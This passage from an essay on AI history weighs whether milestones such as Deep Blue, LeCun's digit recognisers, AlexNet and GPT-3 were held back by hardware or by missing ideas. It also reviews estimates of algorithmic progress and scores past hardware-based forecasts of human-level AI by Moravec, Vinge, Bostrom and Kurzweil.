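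Developers of large language models do most of their testing on small models, so a hundred full-sized trials is the wrong assumption for GPT-3. China's 2013 supercomputer Tianhe-2 would have trained GPT-3 in under eleven months at a third of its listed speed. The earliest realistic date for training GPT-3 is therefore about 2014.

### Karpathy's trip to 1989

LeCun and colleagues had trained a much smaller digit recogniser in 1989, on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from American postcodes. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, re-created it to see how much thirty-three years of ideas would improve it. The training that had taken three days on a Sun workstation took about 90 seconds on his laptop.

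The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same 16 × 16 pixels. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, while the original had misread 102. He then changed the method one step at a time:

| Version | Test digits misread | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Re-creation of the 1989 network | 82 | 4.1% |
| Different measure of error in training | 87 | 4.4% |
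| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 | 3.6% |
| Shifting the images by a pixel at random, with longer training | 43 | 2.2% |
| Switching off some units at random (dropout), with simpler units and longer training | 32 | 1.6% |

Newer methods alone cut the errors by about 60%. Training the 1989 version on 50,000 images instead of 7,291 helped less, cutting them from 82 to 54. Doing both cut them to 24.

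Karpathy seems to have judged each change by its effect on the test digits, which makes the final figures look a little too good. With so few errors, a difference such as 32 versus 24 could also be partly luck. But the large drop in errors is convincing, and the improved version needed only about four times as much training. The 1989 team could have run it in twelve days on the workstation it had, so those extra errors were due to missing ideas. Karpathy thought further progress would soon have required a bigger computer.

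His figures also show how little computing the original took. Each image needed about 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition, and training involved 167,693 image presentations. With the backward pass, the total is about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which a Cray-1 could have done in seven minutes.

A single PDP-10, a type of machine that AI laboratories had from the late 1960s, would have been enough. The Sun ran at about 10 MIPS and a PDP-10 at 1 MIPS, so the work would have taken roughly a month, which is a long time to occupy a shared computer. The result was also useful, because it led to the networks that read cheques for banks. A lack of hardware explains the delay less well in this case than in any of the others here.

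Even the IBM 704 of 1954, at 12,000 operations a second, could in principle have completed the training run in about two months, though a machine built from vacuum tubes would have broken down many times. Bill Highleyman, who collected handwritten characters at Bell Laboratories, had tried something similar in his doctoral project, fitting a simple recogniser to examples by gradual adjustment, much as later networks do. He considered the project a failure, decided that the computers of 1959 could not handle the task, and left the field. He was perhaps wrong about a single run, but he would have needed many runs, and he had only a fraction of the data.

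### Transformers on a PDP-11

Hobbyists have gone further and run modern networks on real old machines. In *ATTN/11*, dbrll describes training a tiny transformer in five and a half minutes on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The network has 1,216 parameters and uses about 19,000 bytes of memory. It learns to reverse a list of eight digits, which is harder than it sounds because the network has to learn from examples where each digit should move.

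The first version, written in the programming language Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours to train. dbrll made training about seventy times faster on the same hardware by choosing a separate learning rate for each part of the network, rewriting the program in the machine's own instructions, using whole-number arithmetic, and replacing slow functions with tables. dbrll worked out these changes with modern software, including AI assistants, so a programmer in 1976 could not have tuned the network so easily.

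Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) says that dbrll also used an IBM computer from the 1960s, but dbrll only estimates the training time on that machine, possibly a week for the slow version. According to daily.dev's *Training a neural network on a vintage PDP-11 from 1979*, a faster PDP-11/44 trains the same kind of network in about three and a half minutes.

A transformer with 25,000 parameters runs on a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters* (adunk) reports that the model takes about a minute per token. At the same rate per parameter, and with unlimited memory, GPT-3 would need about thirteen years per token.

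So the transformer could have existed as a program in the 1970s, but it would have been a slow way to do something trivial, because an ordinary program reverses eight digits in a few instructions. A laboratory that stumbled on the design in 1976 would have had no reason to expect that a version a hundred million times larger would write essays. The 1989 digit recogniser, by contrast, was already useful at a size that a PDP-10 could train.

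### How long was each gap?

This table uses the earliest dates that remain after the corrections above. Except for the PDP-10, the machines were among the most powerful of their time.

| Achievement | Possible from | Done in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1976, on a Cray-1 | 1997 | 21 years |
| First LeCun digit recogniser | Late 1960s, on a PDP-10 | 1989 | About 20 years |
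| LeNet-5 | 1976, on a Cray-1 | 1998 | 22 years |
| AlexNet | 2002, on the Earth Simulator | 2012 | 10 years |
| GPT-3 | 2014, on Tianhe-2 | 2020 | 6 years |

Ideas explain nearly all of the gap for the first digit recogniser. Both LeCun networks depend on *backpropagation*, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970 and Paul Werbos discussed using it for learning in 1974, but few researchers adopted it until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated it in 1986. LeCun's recogniser followed within three years. Data was a much smaller obstacle because the post office had plenty of handwritten digits.

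Missing ideas held back LeNet-5 for the ten years up to 1986, and the price of computing held it back for most of the next twelve. At the speed the Sun achieved in 1989, training LeNet-5 would have taken about four months. By the early 1990s a trial took up to three weeks, and in 1998 LeCun's team needed two or three days. A Cray-1 would have avoided the wait, but few groups could have had one for months for digit recognition.

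In chess, it is harder to separate the role of ideas from the price of hardware. The Cray-1 date assumes software that took another forty years to write, so by that measure the whole gap is conceptual. Deep Blue's team reached the milestone sooner by spending money on chips to make up for its program's weaknesses. Without the chips, and with ordinary progress in software, the date would have been about 2006.

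AlexNet was delayed mainly by a lack of data. ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on, appeared only in 2009, three years before AlexNet. By then the computing was cheap. AlexNet also used dropout, which Hinton's group had only just introduced, but Karpathy's experiment suggests that a network without it would still have worked, though less well.

GPT-3 depended on the Transformer, which was not introduced until 2017. An older design would not have been a practical substitute. If an LSTM needed 29 times as much computing, the largest difference that Gundlach and colleagues measured, training on Tianhe-2 would have taken about 25 years instead of eleven months. After 2017 the obstacle was mostly money and the willingness to spend it. Until there was evidence from smaller models that the method kept improving with size, it would have been hard to persuade the owners of a national supercomputer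 to use it for most of a year to train a model to predict the next word.

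## Did the new methods themselves depend on faster machines?

GPT-3 came late partly because nobody would have provided a national supercomputer to train it before smaller models had succeeded, and training those smaller models also required computing power. Dividing a delay into a physical part and a conceptual part assumes that ideas and machines develop independently. The history of neural networks is a good test of that assumption, because each step has a date for the idea and a rough date for a machine that could run it.

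### The perceptron's missing layer

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, published the perceptron in 1958 and first tried it on an IBM 704. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. According to lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, it learns by adjusting the weights after each example, increasing them if the output was too low and decreasing them if it was too high.

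A perceptron can't learn "one or the other but not both", however fast the computer. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 only when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold θ. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It must output 1 when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ. Their sum is then greater than 2θ, and therefore greater than θ, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

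A second layer of units does fix it, but Rosenblatt's rule can't train one, because nobody knows what a unit in the middle of the network should have output. The threshold also makes training harder, because a small change to a weight usually leaves the output exactly the same, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation replaces the threshold with a smooth curve and uses the chain rule of calculus, working backward from the output, to find how much each weight contributed to the error.

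Several people found this independently. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of course slides, list a linear version by Bryson and Ho in 1969, Werbos in 1974, Rumelhart and colleagues in 1981, and both Parker and LeCun in 1985. (Linnainmaa, who isn't on the list, was studying rounding errors in 1970, not learning.)

None of the new methods required a faster computer. In one demonstration from the famous 1986 paper, a network learned to tell whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical. It had 17 adjustable numbers and needed 1,425 passes through 64 examples. At six operations per number per example, that is about 9 million operations, which would take about ten seconds on a PDP-10 or 13 minutes on an IBM 704. Computing the smooth curves would add to this, but not enough to matter. Machines fast enough for this existed at least sixteen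 years before the idea, if one counts from Linnainmaa. Cheaper computers may still have encouraged the cluster of rediscoveries in the early 1980s, since more people could try out odd ideas.

### Why did researchers give up on backpropagation?

A method that can learn from 64 examples isn't necessarily useful. By the late 1990s, according to Hinton and colleagues, most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation, although companies still used it to detect credit card fraud. Backpropagation didn't seem to benefit from several hidden layers, except in networks like LeCun's. Support vector machines, a rival method, worked better, took less expertise and gave repeatable results.

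In slides from 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton wrote that "we all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed". He gave four reasons for the failure of 1986:

- The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- The computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers chose the starting weights "in a stupid way".
- They used the wrong type of non-linearity, meaning the wrong curve in place of the perceptron's threshold.

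Two of these are physical and two are conceptual. The numbers are rough. According to the earlier course slides, computers were only thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. But those slides are about a failure in the 1990s. By Nordhaus's figures, computing became about 1,700 times cheaper between 1985 and 1995, so the two estimates of speed may agree. "Millions" also fits a later comparison. AlexNet took about eight million times as much computing as LeCun's 1989 digit recogniser and ran for about twice as long, so its hardware was some four million times as fast.

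The two conceptual mistakes are related. As the error signal travels back through a network, each layer multiplies it by the layer's weights and by the slope of the curve. The slope of the usual curve, the logistic function, is at most a quarter, so after ten layers the slopes alone have shrunk the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the starting weights don't make up for this, the early layers hardly learn. The *rectified linear unit*, which outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, has a slope of 1 for positive x, so it doesn't shrink the signal there. It is also easier to compute. Kunihiko Fukushima had used it in a vision network in 1969, so this improvement didn't depend on faster machines.

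Hinton's four reasons can substitute for one another. Another set of notes from the University of Waterloo describes how Hinton, Osindero and Teh showed in 2006 that backpropagation works if the starting weights are well chosen. They found such weights by first training one layer at a time on unlabelled data, a step called pre-training. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland did without this step, which had looked like the missing idea. They kept an old-fashioned activation curve and trained networks with up to 12 million weights by ordinary backpropagation on graphics processors, using distorted copies of the images as extra examples. Their best network misread only 0.35% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, a record at the time. In his 2015 slides, Hinton said that pre-training wasn't needed to make the learning work, though it helps a lot when labelled data is scarce.

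So enough computing made the conceptual mistakes matter less, at least for digits. Conversely, Karpathy's experiment showed that newer ideas could reduce the 1989 recogniser's errors on hardware that its designers already had. The failure therefore can't be divided into separate shares for each item on the list.

Hinton is also an interested party, since he defended neural networks for decades and the list implies that he was right to. To his credit, two of the four reasons he lists are his own field's mistakes.

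### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

Each output of a network layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and the program handles 1,000 examples together, it has to multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. That requires a million sums of 1,000 products each, or two billion operations.

No sum depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can compute thousands of sums at the same time. The two matrices together contain only two million numbers, and each number is used in a thousand of the sums, so a chip that keeps numbers nearby after fetching them can do a lot of arithmetic each time it reads from memory.

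Ordinary processors are good at following any complicated series of instructions, but Hooker (2020) explains in *The Hardware Lottery* that they run short of data because everything passes through a single channel to memory. To draw a scene in a game, a graphics processor repeats one short calculation for millions of pixels, so its designers fill most of the chip with simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. Multiplying matrices follows the same pattern, but a program that searches chess positions or applies rules of logic soon has to do something different in each case, which would leave many of the units idle.

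Early users of graphics processors had to write their calculations as drawing operations, until Nvidia released general programming tools in 2007. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford reported that a graphics processor trained large networks up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks.

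A 70-fold gain is a little over six doublings, which ordinary processors would have achieved in about seven years at Nordhaus's rate for 1995 to 2006. The 70-fold figure may also overstate the advantage of graphics processors. Engineers at Intel, who had an obvious interest in the result, compared the two kinds of chip on 14 tasks in 2010. When they tuned the programs carefully for both, graphics processors were only 2.5 times as fast on average, a gap that ordinary processors would have closed in about a year and a half at the same rate.

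### Did the hardware choose the winners?

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost. Most of the parts existed by 1989, she writes, but researchers didn't widely accept deep networks for another two decades or more, largely because the available hardware didn't suit the networks.

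The available software also made neural network research harder. The main languages of AI research, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules, so people working on networks had to write in lower-level languages. Engineers designed chips for neural networks around 1990, but the designs didn't last because each revision needed custom silicon and there were no ordinary consumers to share the cost. According to Hooker, developing a modern chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years.

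Hooker's account explains why hand-written rules were popular, since they ran well on the computers and languages that people had. But it exaggerates how badly ordinary processors suited networks, which they could train, though expensively. LeCun's first recogniser learned on an ordinary workstation, and Google's 2012 experiment with YouTube images used 16,000 ordinary processor cores. If graphics processors were worth between one and a half and seven years of progress, they can't explain a delay of decades. Most of the delay caused by hardware must come from the general price of computing. Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

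*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) raises a different objection, that researchers can also influence what hardware companies build, and can develop algorithms for new machines before the machines are widely available. That is easier now that AI laboratories are among the chip makers' largest customers than it was in 1990, when a group working on neural networks had little to offer a chip company.

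The Transformer is a better example of hardware shaping an idea. The LSTM, its main predecessor, reads a text one token at a time, and each step needs the result of the step before. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row, which leaves much of a graphics processor idle. During training, a Transformer handles all the tokens together, comparing each with the others in a few large matrix multiplications. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, to as many as a million for 1,000 tokens, but a graphics processor does this arithmetic quickly. Parallel training was one of the main reasons the Transformer's designers gave for building it this way. Hinton told Radical Ventures, an investment firm, that Transformers "worked much better on our current computers".

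The Transformer solved a problem that researchers met only because they were using graphics processors. The hardware came before the idea, since researchers had been training networks on these processors for more than a decade by 2017. The Transformer replaced a sequence of steps with a larger number of simultaneous comparisons. That would have been no help on a PDP-10, which did one thing at a time.

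Researchers may now be overlooking other ideas for the same reason. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which repeatedly refines a whole passage and has to compete with Transformers on hardware optimised for them.

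### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly chose the wrong ideas because they ignored the falling price of computing. He writes that general methods that use computation have proved the most effective "by a large margin". Most researchers, he says, work as if the computing available to them will stay the same, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer time than a typical project, far more computing becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it do better. He gives chess, Go, speech recognition and vision as examples.

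If Sutton is right, some ideas came late because researchers misjudged how computing hardware would develop. A researcher in 1965 who expected computers to stay expensive would sensibly have written rules by hand and learned little about methods that need a large machine.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that successful networks contain plenty of human knowledge. For instance, the designers of convolutional networks like LeCun's and AlexNet built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. The economist Brad DeLong accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) he asks for what range of problems this is true.

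A more serious problem is that someone in 1965 couldn't have used the lesson to choose among general methods. Logical inference is about as general as a method can be, and it can use any amount of computation. Japan's Fifth Generation project made it roughly a thousand times faster, but the results were disappointing. Sutton could tell which methods scale well because he was writing after people had tried them on large machines.

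### How do researchers measure progress in methods?

The usual approach is to pick a fixed level of performance and measure how much computing different years' methods need to reach it. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition. They found that training a network to match AlexNet took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, which means the computing needed halved every 16 months.

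Katja Grace made an earlier, broader comparison in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She looked at six fields: logical satisfiability, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physical simulation, optimisation, and machine learning. The gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. The data was noisy, but most of the improvement came in small steps.

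How much faster a new factoring method is depends on the size of the numbers. The number field sieve is the fastest known method for very large numbers, but it is slower than an older method on numbers below about 100 digits.

For language models, the standard estimate came from Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to the published results of a few hundred systems and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Ho's model assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if every laboratory used the same ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter by one of the people behind the estimate, calls this assumption "clearly false". It cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true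 growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around another problem, which is that most tests become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Each model m gets a capability C and each test b a difficulty D, and the expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α depends on the test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

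C = k log F + q

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and q is the quality of the algorithms and data. They measured k within three families of Llama models, because models in a family differ in size but not in method. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

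Small errors in k change the estimated gain a lot because k is in an exponent. Two of the Llama families imply a yearly gain of four- or fivefold, and the third implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50. They also assume that gains are the same at every scale, and say they didn't have enough data to test this.

Aaron Scher of MIRI gave an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach a given score fell between 2023 and 2025. The rate ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score, with a median of 16-fold and an average, weighted by his judgement of the data, of nearly 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold reduction over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

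Critics replied that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable. They also said that newer models often do more computing while answering a question, which a count of training compute misses. The method can go wrong. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold (5¹²) improvement per year.

Scher measured *catch-up*, how quickly others can repeat an achievement with less compute, rather than how quickly methods improve at the frontier. Catch-up can be faster because a large model can help train a small one, a technique called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train, but BERT had to be trained first. A 1965 laboratory would have had no large model to copy, so catch-up rates are weak evidence of what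 it could have done with better ideas.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on what all these estimates measure. They removed the improvements in a small modern Transformer one at a time and found that most had cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from the LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined saving was only 7.9. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total saving for small networks stayed under a factor of 100, far below 22,000.

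They attribute most of the difference to improvements that grow with scale. When they extended their trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, they found a 3,360-fold total gain. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, these account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

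Growth like this follows whenever two methods improve at different rates. Suppose the old method's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ as compute C increases, and the new method's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, with b greater than a. Then the factor by which the new method saves compute is proportional to

C^(1 − a/b)

and it keeps growing as long as C does. If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the saving is the same at every size.

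Epoch AI estimates from one of the experiments that the Transformer's compute saving was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the saving by about 2.6. If the same trend held for smaller networks, the Transformer's advantage would disappear at around 10¹³ FLOP, which a PDP-10 would take between four and five months to perform. A tenfold advantage would require about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would take 95 years on a PDP-10 or a week on a good personal computer from the early 2000s.

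These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates because they extrapolate a trend well below the sizes it describes best. The 2023 figures extrapolate it much further above that range. Epoch AI objects that the largest experiments used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, over ten thousand times less than those runs, and suspects that better data explains much of the progress. For example, models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale. The Epoch AI author's best guess is still that algorithms and data together produce a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

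If a large part of the gain does depend on scale, nobody can divide the credit between ideas and hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose both start at 10, so capability is 100, and both later rise to 100, which brings capability to 10,000. If the algorithms improve first, nothing happens until the compute arrives, and hardware seems to deserve credit for the whole hundredfold gain. If the compute comes first, capability rises tenfold, and then the algorithms provide another tenfold. The beginning and the end are the same in both histories, and only the order of events decides how much credit the hardware gets.

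Measured progress also depends on which older model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent mixture-of-experts Transformers, trained with ever more compute, have an advantage over LSTMs that grows by about 63% a year, but a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that recent ideas may suit large machines because researchers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that work well at large scale. If so, some of the ideas missing in 1965 only make sense on later machines. Alpha-beta pruning, which researchers did find in the 1950s, is by contrast the kind of idea that is useful on a small machine.

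### Can researchers do without the experiments?

A method that works only at scale is also hard to recognise. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas are useful only at large scale. Epoch AI thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, though people could have had the idea when GPT-2 was current.

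Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, but it had no convincing test for about ten years. Hinton recalls in the Radical Ventures interview that many sceptics were persuaded only when Alex Graves showed that the LSTM could read Arabic handwriting.

In 2025, Peter Barnett of MIRI examined how much compute it had taken to develop 36 innovations used in two recent language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that used a lot, the amount of compute doubled every year. But about half of the 36 would have been possible even if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, which suggests that many ideas don't need experiments at the frontier scale. That cap is still far above what researchers had in 1965. Training GPT-2 took on the order of 10²¹ FLOP, which would take a PDP-10 more than 30 million years.

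Whitfill and Wu estimate two models, which lead to opposite conclusions. The first implies that research labour can easily replace compute, so a field with slow computers could have made up for them by hiring more people. The second assumes that progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models, and it implies that extra people are worth almost nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, which would be far better evidence.

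Neither model fits 1965 well. The largest learning programs of the time were small enough for many laboratories to run, but even the largest experiment anyone could run was too small for some methods to show an advantage.

We therefore need to ask how large an experiment it takes to show that each missing idea is good. For backpropagation, it takes about 9 million operations. This case fits well with McCarthy's view that the field needed ideas more than speed. If a few more people had been thinking about the perceptron's missing layer, they might have found the solution decades earlier.

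Extra people would have helped much less with the Transformer. A theorist in 1965 could have written down its equations, since they contain nothing more advanced than matrix multiplication and exponentials. But simpler methods would have done better in every test that a laboratory could then run, so the theorist's colleagues could reasonably have ignored the Transformer for the next thirty years.

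## Have forecasts built on computing trends done better?

A forecaster in 1965 could have plotted the price of computing and estimated when better machines would arrive, though they could not have known which methods would work on those machines. From the 1970s, several people made such forecasts, using some form of the waiting-time formula with an estimate of the brain's computing power as the target. If the founders' mistake was to neglect infrastructure, these forecasts should have been more accurate than theirs.

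Some general evidence favours forecasts built on computing trends. Muehlhauser cites a 2012 review by Mullins, the most thorough he had seen, which suggests that extrapolating measured trends usually predicts technology better than expert judgment does. Even so, he put very little weight on hardware extrapolations for AI, partly because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude. The claim that enough computing will be available by some date needs to be scored separately from the claim that intelligent machines will follow.

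### Moravec's receding date

In 1976 Moravec thought that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing within ten years. It was one of a series of forecasts that he made between 1974 and 1998. The others, mostly from his own 2004 account, show the date moving back:

| Forecast made | Operations a second needed | Who would pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | An Apollo-scale project costing billions | About 1984 |
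| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A sponsor as generous as the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A buyer with $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A buyer with $1,000 | The 2020s |

Moravec's forecast date slipped by about 45 years between the first row and the last. His computing requirement rose a hundredfold, which takes under seven doublings of computing power per dollar to offset and adds ten to thirteen years. His assumed budget fell from a few billion dollars to a thousand, which takes more than twenty doublings and adds at least thirty years. The date therefore moved mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a large machine.

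The 1998 requirement comes from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Moravec describes it, the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. In the mid-1980s Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead, which gave a tenth as much. He switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

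He checked the estimate against chess. He put Deep Blue at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the later experiments with Stockfish suggest that a better program could play at Kasparov's level on 10 to 25 MIPS. Deep Blue's speed reflects how its builders wrote their program, so it can't confirm an estimate of the brain's computing power.

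The hardware forecast did well on speed. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card, the RTX 4090, that could do about 83 trillion operations a second at standard precision and several times as many at low precision. It cost $1,599, which is less than $1,000 in 1998 dollars, not including the computer needed to run it.

Moravec's forecast was less accurate for memory. He expected a human-equivalent machine to need 100 million megabytes, based on the usual ratio of one megabyte for each MIPS, which lets a machine scan its whole memory in a second. The RTX 4090 has 24,000 megabytes, about 4,000 times too few. Disks of the required size would cost around $1,400 at the lowest price Backblaze has paid, but reading them through once would take most of a day. The ratio of memory to speed had looked dependable for fifty years, but it did not hold for the chips that AI came to use.

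Moravec also saw that teaching a machine takes more computing than running it. He suggested training programs at a factory, on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, and then copying the results. If the robot's computer matched his estimate for the brain, such a supercomputer would do 10¹⁷ operations a second. It could train GPT-3 in about 36 days, but would need about 160 years for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

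Moravec's capability forecasts have done worse. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second by about 2010, and that strong AI (machines of general human ability) would come with them. Yudkowsky says that these supercomputers came in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already more than three times that fast in 2002. Supercomputers therefore reached the projected speed eight years early, but without strong AI.

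### Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence on the steady improvement in hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising this within the next thirty, so Vinge gave dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected many false starts with the software, so success would come some time after computers had overtaken the brain in raw power.

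Instead of calculating the brain's computing power himself, Vinge reported a debate about it at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Another thought single neurons might be so powerful that computers were short by a factor of ten billion. Because these estimates differ so much, even a perfect forecast of computing prices would give a range of dates many decades wide.

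Bostrom's hardware predictions were about right. He expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L passed it in 2005. He expected 10¹⁷, his upper figure, between 2015 and 2024, and the American supercomputer Summit passed it in 2018. He also thought leading AI laboratories would have human-equivalent machines within ten years of the first ones. In 2016, eleven years after Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴, Nvidia began selling a $129,000 computer for AI research that could do 1.7 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second.

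For software, Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to copy them, but they didn't. He also wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well, and he looked to more brain-like learning rules instead. In 2012 AlexNet, a far larger network trained with backpropagation, won the ImageNet competition, so AI had a breakthrough in the year he named, but through a method he had doubted. In 2005 he had noted that computers had passed the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

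The inventor Ray Kurzweil set a harder target. Yudkowsky reports that by 2001 Kurzweil had calculated that a $1,000 computer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, his estimate for a human brain, in 2023. The RTX 4090, which cost roughly that much after adjusting for inflation, was still 30 to 240 times too slow, depending on the numerical precision used. Price-performance was doubling about every year when Kurzweil was writing, but improvement has since slowed. If price-performance doubles every two years, closing that gap would take ten to sixteen years.

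Kurzweil's date for machines reaching human level is 2029, which the publisher's description of his *The Singularity is Nearer* traces to his books of 1999 and 2005. He expected the singularity, a much larger transformation, in the 2040s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that he also thought substantial progress in software was necessary. If machines do reach human level by 2029, his date will have been right even though the hardware forecasts he based it on were badly wrong.

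| Forecast | Computing | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ in a supercomputer by 2010: reached by 2002 | Strong AI about 2010: missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Match the brain between 2002 and 2032: reached in 2005 on Moravec's estimate | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030: still open |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10¹⁴ by 2004–2008 and 10¹⁷ by 2015–2024: reached in 2005 and 2018 | Brain's principles known by 2012: missed |
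| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 in the 2020s: reached for speed, far short on memory | Machines matching people at everything by about 2050: still open |
| Kurzweil, 1999–2005 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by 2023: 30 to 240 times short | Human level by 2029: still open |

The computing forecasts have clearly done better than the capability forecasts. But the founders didn't publish comparable price forecasts, and the only capability forecasts whose dates have passed were wrong. Vinge and Bostrom also gave much wider ranges than Simon and Newell did, which makes a forecast easier to meet.

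### How Cotra's model works

These forecasters mostly compared computers with a brain that had already learned. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) instead asked how much computing it would take to train a system. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

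She started from a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and added a factor of ten because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less efficient. Existing networks suggested that a system running at 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training compute is then

F × H × KPᵅ

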